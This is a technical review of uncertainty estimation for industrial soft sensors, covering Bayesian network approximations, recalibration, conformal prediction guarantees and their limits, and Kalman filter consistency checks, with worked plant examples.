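Bayesian methods define the disagreement through the posterior distribution, $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$, which weights each parameter setting $\theta$ by how well it fits the data $\mathcal{D}$ and how plausible it was beforehand. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a neural network, so each method approximates it.

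Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(\theta)$, usually an independent normal distribution for each weight, and adjusts $q$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[-\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\right)$$

The first term rewards weights that fit the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises departure from the starting assumptions. Treating the weights as independent is a strong restriction. If two weights have a normal posterior with a correlation of 0.95, the best independent approximation gives each a standard deviation only 31% as large as the true one. A single normal distribution also can't represent separate groups of good solutions.

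Langevin dynamics makes no assumption about the posterior's shape. It takes ordinary training steps of size $\epsilon$ and adds random noise $\xi_t$ to each:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla \log p(\theta_t \mid \mathcal{D}) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi_t$$

With small steps and a long enough run, the weights visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The software stores $n$ sets of weights during the run and later averages their predictions. The weak point is the length of the run, because a chain can stay in one region the whole time.

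Stein variational gradient descent trains $n$ networks side by side and lets them influence each other:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \frac{\epsilon}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[k(\theta_j,\theta_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_j}\log p(\theta_j \mid \mathcal{D}) + \nabla_{\theta_j}k(\theta_j,\theta_i)\right]$$

The kernel $k$ measures how similar two sets of weights are. The first term pulls the networks towards plausible settings and the second pushes them apart. Ma and colleagues note that this repulsion degenerates when there are many weights, so the networks can collapse together.

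Their own method is a diffusion sampler. It starts with all weights at zero and moves them randomly for one unit of artificial time, while a second network $u_\phi$ steers:

$$d\theta_t = u_\phi(t,\theta_t)\,dt + \sqrt{\gamma}\,dB_t, \qquad \theta_0 = 0$$

Here $dB_t$ is random noise and $\gamma$ sets its strength. Training the steering network means minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^1 \frac{\|u_\phi(t,\theta_t)\|^2}{2\gamma}\,dt \;-\; \log\frac{p(\theta_1 \mid \mathcal{D})}{\mathcal{N}(\theta_1 \mid 0, \gamma I)}\right]$$

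The first term penalizes steering, and the second favors end points that are more plausible under the posterior than under unsteered noise. At the minimum, the end points follow the posterior exactly, so each run of the process gives an independent set of weights. In practice, the steering network reaches that minimum only approximately.

### Evidential regression

Evidential regression tries to get both kinds of uncertainty from one pass through one network. In *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), the network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible means and variances. There are four of them, $m$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and they give

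$$\text{estimate} = m, \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

The likelihood of a laboratory result depends on $\beta$ and $\nu$ only through the combination $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$. Two networks with the same $m$ and $\alpha$ can therefore fit the data equally well, even if one estimates a noise of 0.03 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.08 while the other estimates the reverse. Both give the same total uncertainty and therefore the same intervals, but engineers would conclude only from the first network's estimates that extra samples would help. In practice, a penalty term separates $\beta$ from $\nu$, and the developer sets its strength.

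Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin examined the mathematics of deep evidential regression in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (2022) and called the method "a heuristic rather than an exact uncertainty quantification". *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) concludes from theory and experiments that a broad class of such models, regression included, does not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. A plant might still use the total uncertainty after checking its coverage, but it should not rely on the epistemic term alone to decide where to take samples.

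### Cost at run time

| Method | Training | Work for each estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | About $N^3$ operations | About $N^2$ operations |
| Mean-and-variance network | One network | One pass |
| Deep ensemble | $M$ networks | $M$ passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network | $n$ passes |
| Variational network | One network with about twice the parameters | $n$ passes |
| Langevin dynamics | One long run, storing $n$ sets of weights | $n$ passes |
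| Stein method | $n$ networks together | $n$ passes |
| Diffusion sampler | A steering network | $n$ passes |
| Evidential regression | One network | One pass |

The computation needed at run time, shown in the last column, hardly matters for a typical soft sensor. The ammonia model has one hidden layer of 32 units for the mean and two much smaller ones for the noise. It has about 1,000 weights in all, so 64 passes need roughly 64,000 multiplications. Computation matters more when the input is a camera image or the network is very large.

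### Seven methods on two data sets

Ma and colleagues compared their diffusion sampler with five other methods that produce several sets of weights, and with a single network that outputs a mean and a variance. Apart from the single network, each method used 64 sets of weights on the penicillin data and 4, 64 or 128 on the ammonia data. The team repeated every experiment five times and recalibrated none of the methods afterwards, to assess the uncertainty without correction.

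For penicillin, they trained on batches 1 to 60 of the simulator, which ran in open loop or under manual operation, and tested on batches 61 to 90, in which a simple soft sensor guided the controller. The test therefore matches the intended use, under somewhat different conditions from the training. The relation between the light spectrum and the phenylacetic acid is close to linear, so they used a linear model for the mean and a small network for the noise. The ammonia data, split 80/20 by time, needed a neural network for both. The table gives the results with 64 sets of weights, with the ECE in percentage points:

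| Method | Penicillin ECE | Penicillin NLL | Ammonia ECE | Ammonia NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 13.3 | −2.63 | 3.2 | −0.27 |
| Deep ensemble | 6.5 | −2.83 | 2.3 | −0.34 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 14.2 | −2.36 | 10.6 | −0.03 |
| Variational | 4.9 | −2.86 | 9.1 | −0.06 |
| Langevin dynamics | 20.4 | −2.47 | 2.0 | −0.37 |
| Stein method | 11.1 | −2.33 | 1.3 | −0.37 |
| Diffusion sampler | 4.3 | −2.87 | 0.8 | −0.42 |

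The diffusion sampler ranks first in every column, but the order of the other six methods changes between data sets. Langevin dynamics has the worst calibration error on penicillin and the third best on ammonia. The variational method goes from second best to second worst. The rank correlation between the two ECE columns for these six methods is −0.09, so their ranking on one data set would give a plant almost no help in choosing among them for the other.

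Ma and colleagues give a plausible explanation for part of the reversal. They suggest that independent normal weights do little harm in a nearly linear task, whereas the posterior of a neural network is more complicated. They attribute the sampling methods' poor penicillin results to the limited number of samples and slow movement through the posterior. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the result for Langevin dynamics, because its error varied by only 0.8 points. The errors of the single network and dropout varied by about 9 and 10 points on the same data, so their penicillin rankings are much less certain.

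More computation does not necessarily improve dropout's calibration. On the ammonia data, its ECE rose from 7.6 points with 4 passes to 10.6 with 64 and 10.9 with 128. Extra passes approximate the dropout distribution more closely, which helps only if that distribution is right. The ECE does not show whether the intervals were too wide or too narrow, but the squared errors suggest they were too wide. Averaging $n$ independent passes leaves $V/n$ of error from the random choice of units, where $V$ is the variance between passes. The mean squared error fell from 0.060 with 4 passes to 0.050 with 64, which puts $V$ at about 0.044. The variance between passes was therefore nearly as large as the mean squared error, even before adding the noise term. Extra passes probably made the intervals' excess width worse by reducing the errors inside them. That would not fit the paper's general account,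 in which the intervals from approximate methods contain the true value too rarely.

The diffusion sampler's mean squared error on the ammonia data was 0.025 with 4, 64 and 128 sets of weights, so by the same arithmetic the sampled networks must have given very similar estimates. The epistemic term was apparently small over the test period, and the good coverage came mostly from the learned noise. This is a good result for steady operation, but it is little evidence of whether the intervals would widen at an unfamiliar load. The comparison also comes from the method's own developers.

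### Recalibration on held-out results

An engineer can also leave the model as it is and correct its intervals with laboratory results that it has not seen. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, multiply every stated standard deviation by one factor $s$, which they choose to minimise the negative log-likelihood on $T$ held-out cases. For normal distributions, the solution is

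$$s^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{(y_i - \mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

If the errors are typically 1.5 times the stated standard deviation, then $s = 1.5$ and a stated 0.032 becomes 0.048. The estimates do not change. *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (2023) applies the same correction to ensembles, with a separate factor for each predicted quantity.

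Quantile mapping, the method of Kuleshov and colleagues, corrects the shape of the distribution as well as its width. The engineer computes the PIT value of each held-out result and counts how often these values fall below each level $p$. The engineer then fits a rising curve $R$ to the counts, which converts stated probabilities into observed ones, and replaces $F_x(y)$ with $R(F_x(y))$. If only 80 of 100 results fall below the stated 95% quantile, that value becomes the 80% quantile. On each of eight public data sets, a corrected dropout network had a lower calibration error than an uncorrected ensemble of five networks. However, the correction made Bayesian linear regression slightly worse on two of the eight.

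Levi and colleagues object that quantile mapping can calibrate almost anything on average, including a stated uncertainty that has no relation to the actual errors. In their experiments on finding objects in images, the single factor did about as well as quantile mapping. Neither method can correct a wrong ranking of the uncertainties, but the single factor is easier to fit and explain.

Neither correction distinguishes between operating regimes. If the errors in each regime are normally distributed, the single factor for the earlier example, with 96.5% coverage in steady running and 60% during start-up, would be only about 1.02, and start-up coverage would rise to about 61%. Corrections can also fail outside the conditions where engineers fitted them. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) tests a rising curve that converts stated variance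 into expected squared error. Because the curve is flat beyond the largest variance in the held-out data, the corrected uncertainty is still far too small on higher-energy cases outside the training range.

### Are laboratory results too scarce for this?

Ma and colleagues built the diffusion sampler to avoid recalibration. Every ammonia result requires a laboratory analysis, and they argue that setting some results aside for recalibration is expensive and sometimes infeasible. Two years earlier, in a blast-furnace study that shares three authors with the ammonia paper, Ma, Chen and colleagues had instead argued that recalibration should become a standard procedure. They used 16% of their data, or 1,600 samples, for it.

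The number of results needed depends on the correction. With $T$ independent results and normal errors, the relative random error of the factor $s$ is about $1/\sqrt{2T}$, or 10% for 50 results and 5% for 200. At six samples a day, 200 results take about a month, though correlated results carry less information. Quantile mapping needs more data, especially for the outer quantiles that determine a 95% interval. If results are scarce, Kuleshov and colleagues suggest dividing the data into $K$ parts, training $K$ models that each leave out one part, and averaging their predictions in service. Every result is then used for training, but the plant has to run $K$ models. In their experiments, they recalibrated on the training data and saw no significant overfitting. Doing so would be risky with the large networks that Jordahn and colleagues describe, because their training errors can shrink to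 zero.

Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, made the largest comparison between correcting calibration after training and penalizing miscalibration during training. They tested networks on 57 data sets and set aside 15% of each for recalibration. Corrections after training gave the best calibration, which they explain by showing that quantile mapping is a special case of conformal prediction. Penalizing miscalibration during training gave a better balance between calibration and sharpness, and it needs no separate data for the correction.

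The argument for avoiding held-out data is incomplete, though, because checking calibration also requires such data. Ma and colleagues know that their sampler is well calibrated on the ammonia data only because they tested it on the last fifth of the record. A plant that wants the same assurance must also set aside results, and using part of them to estimate a single correction factor adds little to that requirement.

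A plant in operation also keeps receiving new results. For mineral flotation, where laboratory analysis takes one to two hours, *Cross-Modal Interaction Fusion-Based Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Method for Industrial Froth Flotation Concentrate Grade* (2025) proposes recalibrating on a sliding window of the latest results, for example once per shift. The ammonia plant could use each new chromatograph result first to test the interval the model had already produced, then to help update the factor, and finally as training data. This order lets one result serve all three purposes without making the test result look better than it should.

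## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and what must hold for it?

The single correction factor gives the right interval width only if the errors are roughly normal. Conformal prediction instead sets interval widths directly from a model's past errors, and it guarantees average coverage for any model and any distribution of errors. The guarantee requires past and new cases to be exchangeable, which they often aren't in plants.

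### The split conformal method

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a widely used version, split conformal prediction. An engineer trains the model $\hat\mu$ on one part of the record and sets aside $n$ laboratory results that the model has not seen. For each of these, the engineer computes the absolute error $R_i = |y_i - \hat\mu(x_i)|$, then sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a coverage of $1-\alpha$, the interval around a new estimate is

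$$\hat\mu(x) \pm R_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

where $R_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest error and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 results and 90% coverage, $k = 0.9 \times 100 = 90$. If the 90th smallest error is 0.053 percentage points (an invented figure), an estimate of 0.30% carbon monoxide gets an interval from 0.247 to 0.353%.

The guarantee follows from ranking the new case's error among the 99 calibration errors, from smallest to largest. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The new result lies inside the interval if that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. Ties between errors can only raise this probability. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, because its large errors produce wide intervals. But the model must not have been trained on the calibration results, because its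 errors on them would then tend to be smaller than its error on the new case.

High coverage requires many results. If $k$ is larger than $n$, there is no $k$-th smallest error and the interval is infinite. For example, a 99.9% interval from 99 results would require the 100th smallest of 99 errors. The interval is finite only if $0.999(n+1) \le n$, so the plant needs at least 999 results.

| Coverage | Fewest results for a finite interval | Days at six results a day | Error that sets the width, with 99 results |
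|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 1.5 | 90th smallest |
| 95% | 19 | 3.2 | 95th smallest |
| 99% | 99 | 16.5 | The largest |
| 99.9% | 999 | 166.5 | None (infinite interval) |

Even with 999 results, the 99.9% interval depends entirely on the largest error in the set, so one laboratory mistake could determine its width.

### What the 90% is an average over

Diniz, Pinto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Operational Safety with Conformal Prediction in Soft Sensors*, state the guarantee with both of its limits:

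$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\left(Y_{\text{new}} \in C(X_{\text{new}})\right) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The upper limit holds if no two errors are equal. The probability is an average over the calibration sets that the plant might have drawn and over the new cases that might arrive. A plant draws only one calibration set, though, and may use it for months. If the cases are independent, the coverage it actually gets follows a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. For 99 results and $k = 90$, the mean is 0.90 and the standard deviation is

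$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{101}} \approx 0.030$$

or 3 percentage points. About one calibration set in 17 gives a true coverage below 85%. With 999 results the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

An engineer who wants more certainty about the one calibration set in use can choose a higher rank. Using the 95th smallest of 99 errors instead of the 90th widens the interval, but the true coverage is then at least 90% for about 97 calibration sets in 100.

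### Exchangeability in a plant

Independent cases from a process that never changes are exchangeable. Cases from a plant's record usually aren't, because catalyst ages, feed varies from day to day and operators change the load. If you can work out from the errors alone the order in which the laboratory took the samples, the cases are not exchangeable.

At six samples a day, 99 results cover less than 17 days. Suppose all of them come from steady running at normal load, and the plant then goes to half load, where the errors in the running example have a standard deviation of 0.085 percentage points. The interval of ±0.053 would contain only about 47% of the results there. The theorem is still correct, but it no longer applies because the results are not exchangeable, and the operator's screen would not show the drop in coverage. Acting on the estimates can also break exchangeability, because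 the actions change which operating conditions occur next.

### Why no method covers every input

Even if the data are exchangeable, a method with 90% coverage on average can have only 60% coverage during start-up. An operator would prefer a guarantee that holds for the current sensor readings. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can provide one without assumptions about the process. As Barber and colleagues restate the result, any method that guarantees coverage at every input without such assumptions must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly.

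The reason is that data cannot rule out a sudden change between the points observed. With 26 continuous sensors, the plant practically never sees exactly the same readings twice. A second process could behave like the real one everywhere except in a tiny region around today's readings, where the outlet contains 5% carbon monoxide instead of 0.3%. If the region is small enough, a record of any realistic length will almost certainly contain no sample from it, so the two processes produce the same data. A method that must cover the truth in both cases has to include 5% in its interval. The same reasoning applies to every other value, so the interval for a gas content would have to span most of the range from 0 to 100%.

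Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement: coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ in every group that makes up at least a fraction $\delta$ of all cases. A crude solution is to require average coverage of $1-\alpha\delta$. Even if all the misses fell in one group of size $\delta$, the miss rate in that group would be at most $\alpha\delta/\delta = \alpha$. For 90% coverage in any group as large as start-up, which supplied 4% of the results in the earlier example, the plant would need 99.6% intervals and at least 249 calibration results. If errors are normally distributed, those intervals are 1.75 times as wide as 90% intervals, even during steady running. The paper's main theorem is that no distribution-free method can do substantially better if it must work for every possible group of that size. Research over the next few years led to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage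 control*, which is part of a large literature on what remains possible.

 That 2025 paper still treats the impossibility as a fundamental limit. In practice, the way round it is to name the groups in advance.

### Calibrating each regime separately

If the engineer calibrates the start-up intervals using only start-up results, the rank argument applies within that group, so the guarantee holds for start-up. With 40 start-up results and a 90% coverage target, the 37th smallest error sets the width. Having fewer results makes the coverage less certain, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points even when the results are independent.

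If the 40 results come from only five start-ups, it is safer to treat each start-up as a single calibration point. The engineer can record the largest error in each start-up and use the largest of the five as the interval's half-width. If start-ups are exchangeable, the next one has a one-in-six chance of having a larger error. Five start-ups therefore support a guarantee of at most 83%, but this guarantee covers all sampled results in the next start-up simultaneously.

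Duma, Lamminpää and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty calibration for latent-variable regression models*, form groups automatically. Their models compress many correlated inputs into a few latent variables, which are weighted sums or, in some versions, nonlinear functions of the inputs. The method divides each latent variable into intervals and finds the 95% quantile of the calibration errors in each interval. A new case gets a weighted average of the quantiles for the intervals it falls in. The researchers acknowledge that the exact guarantee no longer holds after this averaging.

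They tested the method on satellite, soil, corn and leaf spectra, none of them from a process plant. For the satellite test they made up a response whose noise grew with the first latent variable, then used separate regions of one image for training, calibration and testing. The target was 95%:

| Method | Coverage | Mean width |
|---|---|---|
| Latent-variable groups | 95.23% | 0.563 |
| One width for all cases | 90.16% | 0.505 |

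Duma and colleagues attribute the single width's shortfall to its inability to adapt to uneven noise, but uneven noise alone cannot explain it. On exchangeable data, a single width still covers 95% on average, because extra hits in quiet areas offset extra misses in noisy ones. A more likely cause is that the test region contained more noisy pixels than the calibration region. Grouping helped because the groups followed the variable that controlled the noise, but a plant would not know that variable in advance.

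In the soil data, with eight intervals, between 4.8 and 13.7% of test results fell outside the predicted range, depending on the number of latent variables. The researchers identified the best settings from these same test results, so the coverage at those settings is probably optimistic. Their method also assigns any case beyond the calibration range to the nearest interval, so the stated uncertainty stops growing where the calibration data end.

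### Intervals that vary in width

The engineer can also vary the interval width with the model's predicted standard deviation. One way is to divide each calibration error by that standard deviation and rank the ratios. If the 90th smallest ratio is 1.7 (an invented figure), the interval is ±1.7 standard deviations. That is ±0.054 percentage points at normal load, where the standard deviation is 0.032, and ±0.145 at half load, where it is 0.085.

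Quantile-based intervals start from a model that estimates a lower limit $l(x)$ and an upper limit $u(x)$ directly. For a 95% quantile, the training loss charges 19 times as much for each unit by which the result exceeds the estimate as for each unit by which it falls short, so the loss is lowest when 95% of results lie below. The calibration score is the distance by which a result falls outside,

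$$E_i = \max\{\,l(x_i) - y_i,\; y_i - u(x_i)\,\}$$

which is negative for a result inside. The engineer finds the $k$-th smallest score and moves both limits outwards by that amount, or inwards if it is negative. Both approaches keep the average guarantee and can give much better intervals in each regime. Neither guarantees coverage in each regime, and if the model is as confident during start-up as in steady running, the widths won't differ.

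*Cross-Modal Interaction Fusion-Based Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Method for Industrial Froth Flotation Concentrate Grade* compares quantile-based intervals with local ones on 1,800 froth images from a tungsten plant, with laboratory results about an hour apart. The local method sets each interval using errors from the calibration images most similar to the new one. With a target of 90%, it covered 92.2% of results with a mean width of 7.94, while the quantile-based intervals covered 85.1% with a mean width of 6.34. The paper attributes the shortfall to bias in the estimated quantiles, but correct calibration compensates for such bias on average. The shortfall could also be due to chance. With 180 results for calibration and 180 for testing, the standard deviation of the measured coverage is about 3.2 points even if all results are independent, so a shortfall of 4.9 points is not strong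 evidence against the quantile-based method.

### Weighting for a known shift

If engineers know how operating conditions will change, they can weight the calibration errors to match. Each error gets a weight $w(x) = p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$, the ratio of how common its conditions will be to how common they were. The engineers then add the weights in order, starting from the smallest error, and extend the interval to the error at which the sum reaches 90% of the total weight, which includes the weight of the new case.

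Suppose 5 of the 99 calibration results come from half load, and next month the plant will spend half its time there. Each half-load result gets a weight of about 10 and each of the others about 0.5. The usual formula for the effective number of results, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, then gives about 19, down from 99 with equal weights. Weighting restores the average guarantee only if the weights are correct and the relation between the sensors and carbon monoxide stays the same. An ageing catalyst changes that relation. Weighting also cannot correct for a load at which the plant has never taken a sample.

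### Rolling windows and retraining

A plant that cannot describe the shift can instead use only recent errors for calibration. Diniz and colleagues, whose study is in the University of São Paulo's repository, tried this on a soft sensor for ore flow at a copper plant run by the mining company Vale. The belt scale is well downstream of the feeder, so the sensor estimates the flow earlier from the first conveyor's motor current, using a linear regression on the mean and standard deviation of the last ten readings.

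The data cover one day at one reading per second. The researchers replayed them with windows of 10 to 100 past errors, in 15 runs of 1,000 readings for each window length, and aimed for 95% coverage. In the runs they show, a window of 100 gave 95.3% coverage with a mean interval width of 286.62 tonnes per hour, and a window of 40 gave 84.9% coverage with a mean width of 243.97 tonnes per hour. They conclude that short windows adapt faster but give lower coverage.

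If the errors had been exchangeable, either window would have given at least 95% coverage. With 40 errors, leaving out the $+1$ in the rank formula would lower this only to about 93%. The low coverage therefore suggests that the errors were far from exchangeable, as expected for readings taken a second apart. When the errors start to grow, the last 40 seconds contain too few large ones to widen the interval in time. The test also has a flaw that favours the method, because the formulas as printed include the current reading's error in its own window. A run of 1,000 readings lasts less than 17 minutes, and the researchers name validation in the plant as the next step.

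A method that updates the model as well as the errors takes longer to test. In *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing*, Gao, Perathoner and colleagues (2026), all employees of the Merck Group, used data from about 1,200 batches of a chemical product made over five years. During those years, a supplier moved production of one raw material to another site, and equipment wear and seasonal changes caused slower drift. Their model predicts a batch's quality from measurements of its raw materials. To save data, they used CV+, which trains several models, each with a different part of the data left out, and uses each model's errors on the part it didn't see. For a 90% target, the guaranteed minimum coverage of CV+ is slightly under 80%, which is lower than that of split conformal prediction, although its actual coverage is usually close to the target.

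Coverage rose as the team retrained more often, both after the supplier's move and under gradual drift. It approached 90% when they retrained every five batches, with intervals about half as wide as the range between the control limits. This is better evidence than one day of conveyor data because it covers five years of real drift, but it comes from one product and one quality measure.

Coverage was above 90% for batches in the middle of the quality range and fell below it near the control limits. Gao and colleagues suspect an unmeasured influence on quality, but they grouped batches by the measured result, so part of the drop would occur even with perfect intervals. Whatever the cause, a 90% interval does not catch 90% of bad batches. Intervals that crossed a control limit flagged just over 80% of the out-of-control batches, while point predictions flagged only 1.9%. Wider intervals flag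 more good batches as well as more bad ones, and the paper does not report how many good batches the intervals flagged.

### Long-run coverage and a bad week

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, corrects the intervals after every hit or miss. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, give the rule. The plant replaces the fixed miss rate $\alpha$ in the interval formula with a working level $\alpha_t$ and updates it by

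$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and $\gamma$ is the step size. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and widens the next interval, while a hit narrows it slightly. Adding up the updates over $T$ results gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t = \alpha + \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

Once $\alpha_t$ reaches zero the interval is infinite and cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ never falls below $-\gamma$. With a target of 10%, a starting level of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.01$, the miss rate over 1,000 results can be at most 11.1%. The bound holds for any sequence of results, exchangeable or not.

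The coverage guarantee is still only an average over time. With these settings, each miss lowers the level by 0.009, so from a level of 0.1 an upset can cause 12 misses in a row, or two days of misses at six samples a day, before the interval becomes infinite. If the upset follows a quiet period of 100 straight hits, the level has risen to 0.2 and 23 consecutive misses are possible. Long-run coverage stays close to 90% because hits in calm weeks offset the misses during the upset, when the operator most needs the interval. A larger step reacts faster, with at most three misses in a row from a level of 0.1 if $\gamma = 0.05$, but the widths then vary more in normal running. Infinite intervals also count as hits, so a plant should report how often they occur.

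### When laboratory results arrive late

The update needs the laboratory result, but the plant keeps issuing estimates before that result arrives. El Halabi and Brandt study a delay of $\tau$ steps, where the rule becomes $\alpha_{t+\tau} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$. They show that this amounts to running $\tau$ separate, interleaved sequences. With $\tau = 5$, the first result affects the level for the sixth estimate, then the eleventh, but not those in between. Each sequence adjusts to an upset using only its own results. If ammonia samples are taken every four hours and results take eight, $\tau$ is 2, and the longest possible run of misses starting from a level of 0.1 doubles to 24 misses, or four days.

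*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) also uses interleaved copies, for a method that has to request each result. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) keeps a single level and updates it whenever a result arrives. It shows that coverage guarantees still hold with delays of up to $D$ rounds, with some constants $D$ times as large, but its experiments test only a one-round delay. In the ammonia example, a single level would allow 13 misses in a row rather than 24, because every late result affects the next interval.

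How much a delay matters also depends on how long disturbances last. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time over which errors stay correlated. In their simulations, this ratio predicted interval performance well when the errors followed a first-order autoregressive series, but less well when the process switched between hidden states. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier example, the current error has a correlation of 0.64 with the error two samples earlier, but only 0.07 with the error twelve samples, or two days, earlier. If feed disturbances last a day and laboratory results take two, the plant widens its intervals after the disturbance has ended.

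## How is uncertainty carried through a process that changes over time?

Intervals that adapt only when a laboratory result arrives always lag behind the process. A Kalman filter also needs laboratory results, but between them it uses a model of the process to predict how both the estimate and its variance change.

### The predict-and-correct cycle

Suppose the outlet carbon monoxide, measured as a deviation from its normal level, follows $x_k = a\,x_{k-1} + w_k$, where $w_k$ is random process noise with variance $Q$. A laboratory result is $z_k = x_k + v_k$, where the laboratory error has variance $R$. Mortada, Falcon and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive KalmanNet*, give the filter's equations in matrix form. For a single quantity, the prediction step is

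$$\hat{x}_k^- = a\,\hat{x}_{k-1}, \qquad P_k^- = a^2 P_{k-1} + Q$$

and the correction step is

$$K_k = \frac{P_k^-}{P_k^- + R}, \qquad \hat{x}_k = \hat{x}_k^- + K_k(z_k - \hat{x}_k^-), \qquad P_k = (1-K_k)\,P_k^-$$

Here $P$ is the variance of the estimate's error, and the minus sign marks values before the new result. The gain $K$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the laboratory value.

In this example with invented figures, the unit is 0.02 percentage points, so the chromatograph error from the earlier example has variance 1. The predicted variance is 4, which gives a gain of $4/(4+1) = 0.8$. If the filter predicted 0.30% and the laboratory finds 0.36%, the new estimate is 0.348%. Its variance is $(1 - 0.8) \times 4 = 0.8$, a standard deviation of about 0.018 percentage points. If $a = 1$ and the process adds a variance of 3.2 before the next sample, the predicted variance returns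 to 4 and the cycle repeats.

Now suppose the engineers have underestimated the process noise, so the filter works with a predicted variance of 1 when the real one is still 4. It uses a gain of 0.5 and reports a variance of 0.5. The real error variance follows from Joseph's formula, which holds for any fixed gain:

$$P = (1-K)^2 P^- + K^2 R = 0.25 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 1 = 1.25$$

If the filter's process noise is set to 0.5 when the true value is 3.2, the filter keeps reporting a variance of 0.5 while the actual variance settles at 1.4. Its 95% intervals then contain the true gas content only about 78% of the time. More data will not correct this, because the filter's variance equations do not use the laboratory values.

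### Two consistency tests

Engineers check a filter by dividing its squared errors by the variances it states. Ko and Shafieezadeh (2026), in *Unscented KalmanNet*, define the two usual versions, the normalised estimation error squared (NEES) and the normalised innovation squared (NIS):

$$\mathrm{NEES} = e^\top P^{-1} e, \qquad \mathrm{NIS} = \nu^\top S^{-1} \nu$$

The vector $e$ is the true state minus the estimate. The innovation $\nu$ is the measurement minus its predicted value, and $S$ is the filter's stated covariance for the innovation, which is $P^- + R$ in the example. If the filter is consistent, the NEES averages to the number of states and the NIS to the number of measurements. *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) explains that averages above the expected range mean the filter is overconfident, and averages below it mean the filter is underconfident. The badly tuned filter above would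 average 2.5 on both tests instead of the correct 1.

*Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out that the NEES is available only in simulation or with an external validation system, because it requires the true state. The NIS requires only the measurements, so a plant can compute it from every laboratory result. For a consistent filter measuring one quantity, the average NIS over 100 results will fall between 0.74 and 1.30 about 95% of the time. This range assumes that the innovations are independent, as they are for a correctly tuned linear filter with normal noise.

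The NIS can average 1 even when the stated variance is wrong. Suppose the filter uses a predicted variance of 1 and a laboratory variance of 4, when the real values are 4 and 1. The innovation variance is 5 in both cases, so the NIS still averages exactly 1. But the gain is 0.2, which gives a stated variance of 0.8 after the update, when the real variance is 2.6. Repeated laboratory analyses of the same gas sample would expose the mistake, because they measure the laboratory variance separately.

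Filters can also be badly overconfident even when their noise settings are correct. Nonlinear processes need approximate versions of the filter, and *Probe Sets for Nonlinear Kalman Filtering* (2026) found in a battery simulation that published versions can be overconfident by several orders of magnitude when measurement noise is low. A recalibrated filter kept its NEES, divided by the number of states, between 0.98 and 1.85. A more precise analyser could therefore make a plant's stated uncertainty less reliable unless engineers retest the filter.

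### Where learning can enter

A network can replace the process model. The variance equations still apply, but $Q$ now covers the network's prediction errors, which an ensemble or a Gaussian process can help estimate. However, model errors are systematic, while the filter treats $w_k$ as independent random noise at every step. Ko and Shafieezadeh show the effect in a simulated chaotic system with three states. They used an unscented Kalman filter, which passes a small set of chosen points through the nonlinear model. When the filter had the correct noise variances but wrong model parameters, its average NEES stayed far above the consistent range of 2.65 to 3.38.

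Hybrid models leave less for the network to get wrong. They keep the physical balances and learn only the part that nobody can write down reliably:

$$x_{k+1} = f_{\text{balance}}(x_k,u_k) + g_\theta(x_k,u_k) + w_k$$

In the shift unit, the carbon that enters must leave, and the heat released must match the carbon monoxide converted. If the model enforces these balances, the learned term $g_\theta$ could be limited to the effect of catalyst ageing on the reaction rate. The balances still hold at loads where the plant has never run, but $g_\theta$ may be inaccurate there, so $Q$ has to be larger at those loads.

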